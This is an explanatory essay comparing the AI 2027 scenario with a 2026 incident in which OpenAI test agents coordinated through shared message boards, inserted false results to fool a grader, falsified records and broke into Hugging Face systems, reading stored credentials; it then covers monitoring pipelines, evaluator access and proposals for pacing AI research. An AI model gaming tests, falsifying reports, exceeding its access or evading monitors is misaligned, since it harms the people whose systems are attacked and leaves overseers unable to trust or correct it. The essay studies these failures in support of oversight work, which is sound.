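This resembled OpenBrain's use of one AI to watch another, and it had similar faults. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying,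 partly because other agents had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They thought that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, but that no group of people could have done the work in six days.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained false results that agents had inserted while testing ways to fool the grader. The false results that the investigators found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

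### How closely the agents resembled OpenBrain's workforce

*Shared communication.* In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks its copies' shared memory so they have to write to one another in English. OpenAI's agents wrote in a compressed form of English that people could follow with enough context. They set up personal mailboxes and later a way of signing messages to prevent impersonation. Their behaviour also suggests that locking one channel helps only if the agents can't find another. After OpenAI wiped the first board on 6 July, new agents built another in two days. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could use such boards, so it may have learned to look for one.

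The agents divided the work among themselves. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget, which gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents recruited others that were almost out of time, persuading them to run experiments likely to ruin their own scores. The group was more loosely organised than the sprawling hierarchy described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Other coordinators led the attack on Hugging Face, agents sometimes overwrote one another's work, and one gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent could have, although they saw no sign that it had found a reliable way to fool the grader by 13 July.

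The agents cooperated more than laboratory games would suggest, since most models in those games betrayed an unknown partner. They shared discoveries freely, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. Training may explain part of this, because OpenAI had taught its models to work in teams with an official collaboration tool. Many agents also believed they had already lost any chance of passing, so they had little to lose by helping others. This is some evidence that copies can form a common plan without instructions, but weaker evidence that they would do so when their interests conflicted.

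These agents' motives were more like those of Agent-3, which tries to look successful, than those of Agent-4, which secretly plans to control its successor. The agents often discussed how to deceive automatic checks but rarely how to deceive people. The investigators relied on AI scans for this finding and acknowledge that the scans could have missed serious cases. They also didn't study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

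In under 13 hours, agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions in the whole attack, most of which failed. Trying so many things quickly let the agents make progress despite poor individual choices. It also increased what Hugging Face called "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". These figures can't be used to calculate a progress multiplier, because the agents weren't improving AI.

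OpenAI took nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face to connect it to its own agents. The two detailed accounts came out on 26 August, 49 days after the main board began. At a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain would make 6.7 years' worth of algorithmic progress in those 49 days. In the scenario, the Oversight Committee votes on Agent-4 only weeks after the first clear warning, which now looks quick.

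OpenAI's test also differed from the scenario in important ways. OpenAI could stop the test without losing systems it depended on, but OpenBrain can't stop Agent-4 so easily because its AI workforce runs the company's research. The test involved about 1,200 agents, compared with OpenBrain's 250,000 copies of Agent-3 in June 2027. Most importantly, OpenAI's agents wrote their reasoning in text. If they had used neuralese, the investigators would have had their messages and actions but little direct evidence of their motives.

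Other cases suggest that the problem extended beyond one test. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had described agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model in limited internal use that failed in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. This case is closer to the scenario because staff were using the model for real work, and more encouraging because they noticed the failures and stopped using it.

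### OpenAI's new monitoring

Before the attack, OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning mainly when staff used coding agents, and much less during training and testing. When it reviewed old training records, it found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack. For example, one agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original, copied it and was rewarded.

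OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says that by October the company was monitoring every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Probes first check a model's internal activity. A second model then reviews what the agent is doing, an AI agent investigates further, and people respond to the remaining cases. People therefore depend on AI overseers to choose which cases they see, as they do at OpenBrain.

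OpenAI also changed how it responds to warnings. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and it expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false. On 27 June, nobody had to show that it was safe to continue. On 19 July, responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert, and agents read 956 stored credentials and other secrets in that time. Even at a multiplier of 50, a company that acted within an hour would make only about two days' worth of algorithmic progress before it stopped.

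OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents described their plans so openly, but an attack is easier to recognise after weeks of studying it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) tested the system as it stood on 21 July, before these changes, and found several new weaknesses.

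The monitoring also depends on models continuing to reason openly. The agents in July tried to falsify records of their actions but showed no sign of trying to hide their reasoning. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their written reasoning, a precaution OpenBrain also takes with Safer-1. But The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model can sometimes evade the monitors under hostile test conditions.

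In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, but as with Agent-3's lies, the monitors may instead be catching a smaller share of its misbehaviour.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Wijk and colleagues could investigate the incident because OpenAI invited them. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes from their review. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts. They asked for more, and the larger set changed their understanding of the incident. For example, they had thought the name of the main coordinating agent referred to a phase of a project.

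Later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI announced longer-lasting arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic said the METR staff it was admitting were like the examiners who work inside banks. OpenAI named its four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings).

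| Outsiders | What they may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators of the July incident | Records and staff interviews that OpenAI agreed to provide | Their own conclusions, after OpenAI removes any non-public information it chooses |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee can see | Reports that Anthropic can't veto, though it can require narrow redactions |
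| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's six | Less than METR's six |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | What each one's agreed scope covers | Independent reports, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays |

Outside evaluators who stay at a company could notice a problem like the May message boards before it becomes an incident, without waiting for an invitation each time. Their value to the public depends on how the companies use their right to redact. Anthropic, for example, heavily redacted METR's assessment of research speed. The companies also let these evaluators in voluntarily. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

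### Staff doubts about unreleased models

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer thought the companies could safely release their strongest internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). These models were far more capable than the public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training stronger models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

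OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. It also said it might slow down or hold models back. The July incident supports Anthropic's first point, because OpenAI had never intended to release the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The sources' accounts don't establish how many employees share their doubts.

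## From July 2026: proposals to keep research at a pace people can oversee

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team asks for a slowdown but can't offer the company any rule that would slow its rivals too. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that AI research could speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The AI Futures Project had published a detailed plan of its own earlier that month.

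### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is another year-by-year story, but it is a recommendation, called Plan A, not a forecast. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the EA Forum. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries behave realistically and try to thwart it when they have reason to.

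Kokotajlo described the plan's four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. First, governments would prevent an intelligence explosion to gain time. Second, companies would publish how they train their models and what they do in their research clusters, but customers' conversations would stay private. Third, other companies and countries would catch up with the leaders, so that no small group controls the best AI. Fourth, if the deal broke down, governments would destroy the data centres built under it, because otherwise the race would restart with ten or a hundred times as much computing power.

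The agreement begins with the United States and China and later expands to include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others check that it does. According to the proposal, China might plausibly agree because it has similar worries about AI and is behind, so an enforced tie would be better than losing.

Verification depends on controlling chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could order them to supply only licensed customers. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, and inspectors could trace many of the rest through sales records. The authors expect 98.5 per cent of them to be found. The governments would then move the chips to licensed sites where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. Alexander expects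 the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox give its initial cost as single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

Companies keep training models at these sites under a shared limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause once AIs match the best human experts. These AIs may not be fully aligned, so the plan relies mainly on containing them. The sites' network connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the models do and report anything suspicious to human monitors. With less pressure to race, companies have no reason to rush into neuralese, so the monitors can read the models' reasoning.

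Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that none of this would contain a superintelligence, so during the pause the expert-level AIs work on alignment under supervision. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. The AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. So even in Plan A, people don't oversee the research that leads to superintelligence, but they get more time to decide which AIs to trust with it.

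### What a decade changes

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast gives a rough idea of how much time people would gain. Its median estimates for the three steps from a superhuman coder to superintelligence were 4, 19 and 95 years of human research, or 118 years in total. The table spreads that work evenly over one year and over ten, assuming people want to review it at 20 points.

| | One year | Ten years |
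|---|---|---|
| Average progress multiplier | 118 | 12 |
| Algorithmic progress during a 30-day review | 9.7 years | 1 year |
| Time available for each of 20 reviews | 18 days | 6 months |

Six months is long enough to repeat experiments, bring in outside experts and hear objections. But a multiplier of 12 is still slightly higher than OpenBrain's in June 2027, when its best researchers are exhausting themselves trying to keep up. Spreading the work over ten years wouldn't be enough if research continued at a steady pace during every review.

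Plan A deals with this by keeping the limit on capability fixed until both governments agree to raise it. If a review takes three months longer than planned, the next step is delayed by three months, and the models don't become more capable in the meantime. The plan also leaves most of those 118 years of research until after the handover in 2040, so people have to keep up with much less of it.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a few months would probably be too short, because a capable, misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Researchers therefore couldn't just run a test, fix what failed and move on. They might have to stop several times before reaching superintelligence and restart some training runs with a different design. Safety measures also take time and computing power, and Kokotajlo thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence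 at maximum speed.

He isn't sure even a decade would be enough, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if people did all the research themselves. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest, human-level AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve the problem in a few years. They would do as much thinking as 100 billion people, more than 6,000 times as much as Agent-4's copies do in September 2027. The volume of work is therefore much harder to check under Plan A. People still have to rely on AI overseers, but they have years to test them, can read their reasoning, and can use overseers built by rival developers.

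The authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5 to 20 per cent. If it does, Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to the one-in-six odds of Russian roulette. Together these figures give a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world both follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo considers every alternative worse, and he doesn't expect people to solve these problems in time.

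### Whether the agreement would last

According to Astral Codex Ten, the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal collapses. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A therefore aims to finish within a decade or two.

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that verification can show whether a country is complying but can't give it a reason to keep complying as its leaders, its technology and the balance of power change. The two sides would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment, each other's initial declarations of how many chips they have, and the bodies that settle disputes. The essay points out that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet, and work on some of them is late or hasn't started.

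The technical part has some independent support. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) found workable ways to verify international AI agreements, although some activities, especially the use of mobile AI devices such as weapons, would be much harder to cover. Early research could make later agreements cheaper and reduce their security risks. But this doesn't answer the political objection. The Journal reported in June 2026 that American officials had repeatedly argued that a slowdown could give China a decisive advantage, although President Trump said he had discussed cooperation on AI safety during a visit to Beijing.

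Either country could also cheat. Plan A assumes that China hides 1.5 per cent of the chips from the start and uses them to train the most dangerous AI it can. It calculates that China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with so little computing power. This is another reason for the plan to finish on time, though a weak one if the inspectors find fewer chips than expected.

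### Davidson's dry tinder

Tom Davidson thinks Plan A could make a failed slowdown much more dangerous than no slowdown. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city while filling the city with flammable buildings. The deal holds back better algorithms from about 2030, but companies keep adding chips, so total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so an explosion would be 25 times faster in 2033 (5²) and about 600 times faster in 2040 (5⁴ = 625).

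An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, too little time for a committee to review anything. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that extra chips could speed up research that much, because researchers would have to wait a week for the result of a week-long experiment however many chips they had. This is a good reason to distrust the one-day figure, but an explosion lasting a month or two would still be too fast for most governments.

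Under the proposal, the United States and China could each destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the deal. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the other side.

Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation and act on it within days, but worries most that they would choose not to act. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would here discourage the victim from enforcing the deal. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own as well. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, to stop the United States from quickly rebuilding. Both countries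 would then fall back on stored chips, and China would be weaker because the United States would have about ten times as many.

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AIs could eventually destroy the data centres of any country that broke the deal, without waiting for human approval. This would prevent slow decisions, but it would take people out of one of the most important decisions in a plan meant to keep them in control.

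Davidson instead favours stopping the building of chips and data centres first and improving algorithms slowly. If the deal collapsed, nobody would have a huge stock of new chips to race with. Governments could also allow more chips later, which would be much easier than persuading companies to destroy those they had already built. But better algorithms leak more easily to secret projects. This approach might also produce smaller models that reason in neuralese, whereas Plan A would use larger models whose reasoning people can read.

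How much the dry tinder matters depends on how likely extinction is without a deal. If it is already 99 per cent likely, a faster intelligence explosion can hardly make things worse. If it is only 10 per cent likely, because a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion, Plan A could create a new danger. Davidson also worries that the plan would help China catch up, but is broadly sympathetic to it and thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

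### Small projects and the cost of delay

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement warned that if researchers can publish freely, somebody may discover an algorithm so efficient that a small group could build a superintelligence on modest hardware. Inspecting large data centres wouldn't stop that. The commenter wanted governments to restrict AI research as they have restricted military radar technology, with security clearances and penalties for sharing discoveries.

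Others replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that perhaps 90 per cent of that progress depends on having a lot of computing power. *Additional research for Plan A* argues that algorithms spread to secret projects but chips don't, so the plan prefers to gain capability from chips. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge a company's safety claims. Even so, Astral Codex Ten accepts that no such deal can work once ordinary academic computers can train a dangerous AI.

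Alexander points out that delay also carries risks, because people waiting for safer AI still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help to prevent. He concludes that the delay should last decades at most. Waiting may do less harm than this suggests, because the expert-level AIs in Plan A would already be curing diseases and doing most paid work, and the economy would be roughly doubling every year.

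Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little. Grace also thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to forget to restart it if the benefits were so large. This argument is strongest for people who think the risk of catastrophe is high, since those who think it is low have more reason to worry about a long delay.

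### Christiano's call for a pause

Plan A needs a treaty, and negotiating one could take longer than the companies need to automate their research. In November 2026, Paul Christiano called for something the companies could start at once. Christiano heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and has led OpenAI's alignment work and the US government's AI Safety Institute. He had just joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his estimate that, without a slowdown, superintelligence has about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that time at around 10 per cent, and significantly higher if companies take no precautions that slow them down.

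Christiano wants companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' weights and research secrets. He argues that if they wait until they have a dangerous model, it may be too late to pause, because China could steal the model in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The American companies would then be afraid to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. The theft of Agent-2 in February has a similar effect in *AI 2027*, and better security might have made it possible to be cautious in October.

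Christiano also doubts that companies' risk assessments are good enough to detect trouble in time. Better graders and fewer loopholes in training should help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks that no single current approach gives people better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, and that companies are hoping AIs will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion.

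It is less clear when the pause should end. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes a pause that lasts until both security and alignment are ready. Outside experts can test a company's security by trying to break in, but there is no agreed test for whether alignment is ready. Davidson's worry about accumulating chips would also apply if companies kept buying them during the pause.

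Critics think a pause could do harm in other ways. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to stop and then resume from a worse position. He prefers to adjust the speed of development, though he says nobody has yet defined what that would mean. Erdil told Patel that it is too early to pause.

The AI Futures Project agrees with Christiano about the first step. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that an American pause might also slow China directly, because Chinese companies would have weaker American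 models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

### Limits tied to oversight

Some AI company leaders now want to set the pace of development by how well they can monitor their models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the legislative principles Amodei published at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* include a speed limit meant to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. But Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

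Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a more specific method. Companies would agree on a series of capability limits, and each would promise not to cross the next one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Research would then have to wait for oversight, however long that took, whereas at OpenBrain oversight has to keep up with research.

Pachocki proposed basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten, its loss is about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10). Companies can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be, so they could have some warning before they reached a limit.

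In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan wants companies to develop shared measures and says they must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. A limit on training compute alone would miss gains from better algorithms, but loss reflects at least the gains from algorithms that improve the first stage of training.

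Even so, Kaplan finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss and thinks a complete scheme would need other measures. One drawback is that loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much better AI researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three more direct measures: how much research AI does, how well people oversee its actions and how the company divides its computing power.

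Limiting the share of computing power that a company uses to make its models more capable could slow that research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027, and estimates that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power this way. If labour and computing power matter equally, cutting the share to 15 per cent would reduce the speed of the research to just under half, or further if the company also had to run fewer AI researchers. The company could use the freed chips for customers and safety research.

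Auditors would have to check that companies weren't disguising one kind of research as another. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) think their basic auditing method is too weak to verify a slowdown, but that stronger measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. They also expect that one extra year won't be enough, and want governments to use it to negotiate a longer-lasting agreement.

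Companies have so far slowed down only briefly and voluntarily. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models after the attack on Hugging Face. Pachocki later wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

### Relying on AI overseers without slowing down

The main alternative to slowing research is to speed up oversight to match. If a trustworthy AI thinks 50 times as fast as a person, it can do 30 days' worth of continuous thinking about a decision in about 14 hours. With a progress multiplier of 50, the company makes 30 days' worth of algorithmic progress in those 14 hours, as much as it would make without AI during a 30-day human review. More copies can check more work, and the overseers can improve as the researchers do. This approach doesn't require the company to give up its lead or wait for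 a treaty.

This is a serious argument, and Plan A also relies on AI overseers. The difficulty is getting a trustworthy overseer before the research becomes too fast for people to check. If the overseer shares the AI researcher's blind spots, or is secretly working with it, a faster overseer only approves bad work sooner. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI reviewers found real errors in formal theorems, but AIs investigating the Hugging Face attack tended to adopt the attackers' point of view.

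A company that wanted to keep going at full speed would need strong evidence that its overseer could catch subtle sabotage in research its staff didn't understand. No company has published such evidence. Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if companies build it in 2027.

### Matching the remedies to the failures

None of these changes fixes the whole problem. Faster overseers, for example, can help with the volume of work but don't give a government more time to decide. The drawbacks listed in the table are approximate, and those for the cap and for readable reasoning come from the AI Futures Project's own estimates and story.

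| Failure of oversight | Change that addresses it | Cost in speed | Tried by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume: AI produces more work than people can check | AI overseers read it all, and a cap on research computing power reduces how much there is | Small for overseers; about a year's delay for a 15 per cent cap | OpenAI monitors all training runs of its strongest models; no government has imposed the cap |
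| Judgement: people can't tell good work from bad | Proof checking, readable reasoning, and a pause at expert level | Little for proof checking; about three months for readable reasoning in the slowdown ending; years for a pause | Proof checking works in mathematics; companies can read much of their models' reasoning; nobody has paused at a set level |
| Decision time: research moves on while people deliberate | Capability stays below a limit until people approve the next step | The full length of each review | Only briefly: the US government stopped Anthropic's models in June, and OpenAI paused some development |
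| Coordination among copies: AIs share mistakes or plans | Separate memories, readable messages, and overseers from other developers | Unknown; copies would share discoveries more slowly | Only in part: OpenAI wiped its agents' message board in July, and new agents built another within two days |
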